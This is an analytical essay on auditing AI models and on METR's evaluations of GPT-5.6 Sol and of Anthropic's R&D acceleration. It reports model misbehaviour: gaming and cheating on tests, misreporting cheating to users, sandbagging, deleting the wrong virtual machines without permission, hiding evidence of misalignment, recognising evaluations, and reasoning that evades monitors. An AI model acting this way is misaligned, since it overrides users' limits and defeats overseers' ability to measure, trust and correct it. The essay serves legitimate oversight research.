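According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors who had the new tool but no training data found the 2025 test model's hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in under 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. Some of the tool's descriptions named the invented Oxford study, although the tool's own training text did not include it. Most attempts still failed, and the choice of layer mattered. When the tool was trained on a later layer, its descriptions never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules of the earlier automated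 audit to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but makes the results harder to compare with older ones.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In the 2025 audit, access to weights came with access to data. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared black-box and white-box methods more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions hidden in encoded text, and the third gave advice suited to a user of one particular gender. A small language model then acted as the auditor and guessed the secret using one tool at a time.

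The most effective method was prefilling, which is black-box. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a related method, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. Secrecy training mostly covered the assistant's messages, so it may not carry over to the user's. These methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Every method did badly with the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly.

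The white-box methods also helped, but less. They included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if its computation stopped there. They scored lower partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it. The researchers also ran the tools on the original models, before the secrets were added. Those outputs didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting the planted secrets.

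Activation oracles later narrowed the gap. They scored 21 percent on the secret-word task, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method, and 59 percent on the encoded instructions, compared with 52 percent. They matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks.

### AuditBench and the gap between tool and investigator

In these tests, the researchers chose the tool and the auditor only had to interpret its output. In a real audit, an investigator also has to decide what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for this harder task. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or example conversations that showed it. They also used two methods to train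 the models not to confess.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
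| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without the helper, the same three black-box techniques scored no better than ordinary chat. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

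White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest models were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training. On these, nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

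A tool can produce good evidence and still not help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Other tools drew the agent away from approaches that worked. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in 37 with Petri's summaries, which pointed to other problems.

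Some methods worked better on particular models than their averages suggest. The agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper, without access to the activations.

The ranking partly reflects how Sheshadri and colleagues made the models. Raw text completion, which gets a model to write document-like text, did best on models trained on documents. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model by current standards, and a better one might make more use of what the tools provide.

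### When the model's explanations are wrong

A white-box tool should be most useful when the model's own explanation is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) tested this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as approving a request when oversight is low and logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

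When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, the best white-box methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods use gradients, which measure how much a slight change to part of the input would shift the output. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. They mostly showed which fields were in the input and seldom showed which ones decided the answer.

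Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can add for an ideal auditor:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* ÷ 2)

*I* is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor has already learned from the model's answers and explanations. If *I* is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the auditor could have found by asking has an *I* of zero and adds nothing. The gain is never below zero for an ideal auditor, who can ignore a useless tool, but the agents in AuditBench often failed to ignore such tools.

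The UK AI Security Institute's exercise, which Taylor and colleagues describe, was harder still because only some of the models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their real ability in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. A second team had the weights and 160 person-hours to identify those two. It classified one of the five models correctly. It labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers and judged one of the actual sandbaggers to be the only model fit to release. The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The deception probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team didn't trust them enough. After another 80 person-hours with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

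### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), before most of these experiments. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testing outputs can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Black-box testers also can't separate a model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

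With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study the model's activations, and fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Sample conversations can only show that it didn't do so in those conversations. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics. The reasoning is sound, but a better classifier might have succeeded, just as a better prompt might have revealed the behavior. They acknowledge that such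 methods are imperfect.

The experiments support their criticism of black-box testing. Chat alone found the planted behaviour in only about a third of AuditBench runs, and transcripts badly misled the institute's team. The evidence for their remedy is mixed. Tools that read activations have usually added little, and sometimes made the investigator perform worse. Access to training data and fine-tuning has done better. Searching the right training data exposed the Oxford documents almost immediately. In the institute's exercise, fine-tuning on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement could not prove that a model had been sandbagging. At present, the case for giving auditors training data and fine-tuning access is stronger than the case for letting them read activations.

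Some of the successful black-box methods also need more access than a public chatbot gives. An ordinary chat window doesn't accept the inputs needed for prefilling, raw text completion or having the model write the user's messages. Cywiński and colleagues call these methods black-box because the auditor sees only text, but a developer still has to permit them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an audit. It argues that black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Most of what Casper and colleagues say is compatible with this, because an auditor with the weights can also run every black-box test. The two papers disagree about when deeper access justifies the risk of a leak. Controlled tools that keep the weights on the developer's machines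 can reduce that risk.

### Planted objectives and ordinary ones

All these success rates come from tests on behaviour that researchers deliberately planted in a model. An objective that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find, and there are good reasons to expect either.

A planted objective can be so easy to find that the test is unrealistic. Training on a small, narrow set of texts can leave traces in the activations even when the model processes unrelated material. In Cywiński and colleagues' first draft, two of the three kinds of model had learned activation patterns so biased towards the secret that white-box tools looked unrealistically good. They retrained these models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related text. The Oxford documents made the 2025 audit easier in another way, by spelling out the biases that the model was exploiting.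 Ordinary training data may contain no such description. The AuditBench agent also knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, which a real auditor wouldn't know. False positives matter much more when most models have no hidden objective.

Tests with planted objectives can also be too hard. The AuditBench models were specifically trained not to confess, which a model with an accidental flaw would not have been. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models resemble the work of a malicious developer. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reason about it in its chain of thought, where a reader could catch it. But it might also adapt and resist attempts to bring out its full ability.

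How a test model is trained can affect how well inspection tools work on it, even when the planted behaviour stays the same. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). Each had one of three harmless quirks, learned through different kinds of training. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of the others had lost so much ability that they repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. A damaged test model can thus make a white-box tool look worse than it is.

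Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that tools that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to work in real audits. The argument assumes that test models are easier to inspect than real ones, but some of them may have been harder to inspect with the logit lens.

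A little evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one such conversation, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions had forbidden and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's visible text never mentioned.

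The first case is convincing because the researchers found the faulty data. The second depends more on trusting the tool, although the false line in the code is suspicious by itself. Both are successes that Anthropic chose to report about its own tool and models. Nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because nobody knows how many other faults those models had.

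## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before OpenAI made the model generally available. Its staff never held the weights. They sent tasks to OpenAI's servers through an API, an interface through which one program uses another, and read what came back. This was grey-box testing, because OpenAI also supplied things that an ordinary customer doesn't get. METR lists what it received:

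- the final version of the model
- a "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards
- the raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for an earlier study of risks inside AI companies

The setup guide reduces the chance that the model fails because the tester configured it badly. METR could check what the model did by running it, but couldn't check OpenAI's questionnaire answers the same way, because the arrangement gave METR no access to the company's internal systems.

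### The 50 percent time horizon

METR is best known for the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than the expert on tasks they complete.

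METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they could, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The professionals knew nothing about the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours.

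An agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts success in 82 percent of attempts at a one-hour task, 50 percent at a 12-hour task and 37 percent at a 30-hour task.

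### Three ways to count cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

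The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the interval for the middle row is about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do.

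Each way of scoring has a flaw. Counting a run as a failure because the model looked up a hidden answer can make the estimate too low, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. But any cheating that METR missed counts as success, which makes the estimate too high. Counting known cheating as success mixes skill at finding loopholes with skill at the work. Leaving out the runs with known cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

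The long tasks matter so much because the set has few of them. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that no task is longer than 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond any task the model attempted. With the β of 0.6 used above, a model that succeeded in 80 percent of attempts at 30-hour tasks would have a time horizon of about 300 hours, roughly ten times the length of the longest task. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

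Results near the top of the range are fragile even without cheating. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced this to just over 7 hours. When METR instead altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

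Cheating rates also vary from test to test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 15 percent for the older GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). METR notes that the wording of the tasks and of the agent software's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Its result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats a lot on METR's tasks, but it doesn't show how often the model cheats in general.

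### The evidence METR used instead

On risk, METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

That conclusion is plausible. OpenAI's own tests also suggested it, since the model solved only some of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. But the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, and the trend describes earlier models, so the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in this one. The part of the evaluation that METR controlled most fully had produced estimates that differed by more than a factor of 20. METR was mainly interpreting evidence it had not collected when it answered the most important question.

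### Review and approval by OpenAI

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and would not cover approval of conclusions about safety. It says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

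OpenAI had already published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), though METR's own contract may have differed in detail. In the excerpts, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, anything the tester creates by using them, and the terms of the agreement. Testers need written approval before they publish, although one excerpt exempts results from the publicly released version of a model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. It offers to pay all its outside testers, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

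METR was free to publish anything based only on information that had since become public. The company's veto therefore covered the parts outsiders would find hardest to check, such as conclusions drawn from the company's internal incidents.

METR's statement that it changed no conclusions is credible, partly because METR also volunteered the less flattering part of what happened. But a right of approval can influence a report even if the developer never uses it, because a tester may leave out a claim it expects to have to defend. METR described milder pressure of this kind in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study for which it wrote the questionnaire. The participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could redact their own non-public information or withdraw without any public notice, but they had no right to approve the final report. Even so,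 METR sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that cheats in a test is willing to cheat under some conditions. Good behaviour is harder to interpret because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well in every test may behave well everywhere, or only when it suspects a test. If it can recognise the tests, more tests of the same kind won't show which is true, because it would behave well in them either way. Bad behaviour can also be misleading, because a model may be careless when it believes that nothing in its environment is real.

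There is experimental evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes experiments that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran with OpenAI on the older model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In a second experiment, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

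A tester with the raw chain of thought can check whether the model mentions being tested. Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that this result is ambiguous, because the model may have recognised fewer tests or may have recognised them without mentioning them.

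OpenAI measured "metagaming", its broader term for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and found slightly more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the tests and definitions were different, but they leave it unclear whether the newer model is more aware of tests. A model can also recognise a test without understanding it. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 percent of samples.

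Apollo concludes that evaluators need white-box access. It cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read activations found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, while the model mentioned a test at a rate of only 0.8 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get at least the raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and its activations. METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol includes only the first two.

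Apollo has an interest here because it does this kind of testing for AI companies. Tools that read activations also make mistakes, and they often added little in the exercises with planted objectives. Apollo's argument for letting evaluators intervene in the model is stronger. An evaluator who can edit the reasoning or suppress a representation can measure how much the model's behaviour changes, which is more informative than estimating how often it silently recognised a test.

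### Reasoning that models no longer write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described reading a model's chain of thought as a promising but fragile way to monitor it for an intent to misbehave, one that would miss some misbehaviour. This monitoring is most useful when a model has to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, because a plan to cheat will then probably appear in the text. It becomes less useful as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

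GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning text was still valuable. AISI gave the model machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategies as cheating, but it then played them down or left them out when it summarised its work for the user. AISI found that monitors with access to the reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable. A black-box tester would therefore have had much weaker evidence than METR did.

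There were already signs that written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring models. OpenAI tested whether the model could follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words, since a model that can do this might also be able to hide a plan. When its reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 1.3 percent of the time, but that was about three times GPT-5.5's rate of 0.4 percent. AISI also found that, without any written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve maths problems with a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

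By December 2026 the decline was much clearer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. An evaluator given the same access that METR had in June may therefore learn less from that access when testing a new model.

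### Does visible misbehaviour show that detection works?

METR called the misbehaviour it saw, and the incidents OpenAI shared with it, a reassuring sign. It reasoned that if OpenAI detects and reports cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or only pretending to share its developers' aims. METR credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring the model's use inside the company, telling METR about the incidents it found, and avoiding training the model against its chain of thought. Such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

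Some of this reassurance is justified. The system card includes embarrassing cases. In one, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one may have been lost. A company that wanted to hide its model's faults would be unlikely to publish this.

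But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one METR draws. Cheating that leaves traces in code is much easier to detect than a model's pretence of sharing its developers' aims, which is meant to go unnoticed. The incidents METR cites also don't show what share of misbehaviour OpenAI caught. To estimate that share, someone has to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors find, as researchers do with hidden objectives. OpenAI has used staged cases to check its monitor for the most serious category of misbehaviour.

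Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also objects that a lack of evidence for serious misalignment is becoming hard to distinguish from skilful lying. It cites METR's reassurance alongside Apollo's finding that the model mentioned tests less often. It describes the clumsiness of the model's cheating as somewhat reassuring. Yet the incidents that OpenAI reported include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI found out about those attempts, but any that succeeded would not appear in its reports.

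METR recognises this limit. It says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Visible cheating could fall because of better training or better concealment, and a tester working through an API would see the same fall either way. METR concludes that telling the two apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, of the kind that Anthropic has given some of METR's staff.

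## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not check what OpenAI told it about events inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly and that outsiders should be able to verify what they do. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. The team would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished models.

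### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

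Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, concludes from the lack of a veto that the company can't silence the evaluators, which is slightly too strong. The terms are still better than those for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

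Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who give the public their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The aim is for evaluators to know roughly as much about Anthropic's systems as the company does.

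### How the evaluators differ from bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, as a commenter to NTIA had in 2024. The daily work is similar. Someone who works in the building can learn which records exist and whom to ask about them, while a visitor mostly sees what the company has prepared.

The comparison with a bank examiner fails when the company doesn't want to cooperate. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. The law entitles examiners to see the bank's records and question its staff, and the bank can't dismiss an examiner it dislikes. METR has only the access that Anthropic agrees to give. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. If METR found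 a dangerous practice, it could tell Anthropic and write about it, but it couldn't order the company to stop.

Publication also matters more to METR than to a bank examiner. Examiners' reports on American banks are normally confidential, but the regulator can still force a bank to fix the problems they describe. METR has no such power over Anthropic. It puts pressure on the company mainly by publishing its findings, so Anthropic weakens that pressure when it removes evidence from a report.

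In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for AI legislation. A law could give evaluators a right of entry that a company couldn't withdraw, whereas Anthropic's current commitment is voluntary.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

On 5 November METR published its first major findings from inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If models help to build their successors, new generations could arrive faster, and evaluators would have less time to test each one.

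The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The work was already in its tenth week when Anthropic announced the new terms in October, so the report is an imperfect test of them.

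METR's main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic maintains its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast the score had grown in two periods:

speed-up = growth per month since October 2025 ÷ growth per month from March 2024 to October 2025

If the score rose by 1 point a month in the earlier period and 1.9 points a month in the later one, the speed-up is 1.9. Anthropic would then have made as much progress in one year at the later rate as in almost two years at the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny gives METR's results under several assumptions.

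| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, with other choices in the analysis | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Whether to include those models matters, since a speed-up of 1.4 is a 40% increase and a speed-up of 1.9 is a 90% increase.

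The overall judgement of about 2 applies to "well-specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success. Research also includes deciding which problem to work on and whether a surprising result is real, and benchmarks are worse at measuring those skills. Brinsa attributes the judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If the causes simply add up, a doubling of the old rate consists of an 80 percent increase from AI and a 20 percent increase from everything else, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR calls its 80 percent estimate substantially uncertain and says other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. That estimate is much less well supported than the 1.9 figure, because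 METR measured the change in the index but had to judge what caused it.

A doubling matters for Anthropic's own rules as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

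1. The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR, but she didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so her conclusion depends on public evidence. That evidence makes her conclusion plausible but can't confirm it, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below 2.

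### What the private risk report added

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess the dangers of its models. METR received a private version of the August 2026 report, which covers the company's models as of 15 July. METR published its assessment of one section as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97.

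The public wording was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2 in both versions. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and the uncertainty in measurements like these is many times larger. A reader of the public version could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was some distance from a doubling. METR was right to suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

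This affected METR's verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

METR also saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it could ask the researchers what the numbers meant. It was useful to know when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. A timeline of progress based on public launches will therefore date some advances too late and omit others.

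According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. If Model 2 is already helping with research, its effect on Anthropic's progress won't appear in any record of public releases.

METR worked from records and interviews and did not test such models itself. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased ones. It therefore relied on Anthropic's scores being accurate, although access to the underlying data and to the people who produced the scores would make it hard for Anthropic to keep up a crude falsehood.

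METR's verdict on the July models also took time to reach the public, appearing 16 weeks after the date the risk report covers. Mowshowitz says that even the report's own delay of about a month now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, the same delay leaves the public twice as far behind.

### What Anthropic removed

According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the November report. This is a broad right, even if the company intended to use it narrowly. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

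As protections, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. It did both, and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in this table or at the relevant point in the text.

With the table, a company can't delete the awkward parts of a report and let readers think they have seen everything. Readers can see when a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, and often what kind of evidence. But they can't tell from the table whether that evidence supports the conclusion. Some of the descriptions are also vague, because METR found some redactions hard to explain without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

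METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and another team with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis because they can't see most of the best evidence for it.

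Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He regrets that Anthropic redacted material on this point. Whether the acceleration will continue matters more for safety than whether it has reached 1.9 or 2, and the strength of METR's evidence depends on how thoroughly it looked for bottlenecks.

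Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because rivals would want to copy a method that makes research faster, and the public has an interest in stopping it from spreading if Amodei is right that AI is advancing too quickly. An evaluator can also be a weak point in a company's security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

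But this reason could justify removing almost anything of value from a report on this subject, because strong evidence about what is speeding up Anthropic's research will nearly always interest its competitors. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how its progress and risks appeared. When the report came out, the company was planning what could be the largest stock market listing ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). There is no evidence that this influenced the redactions, but readers can't judge whether the removed text fits the stated reason without seeing it.

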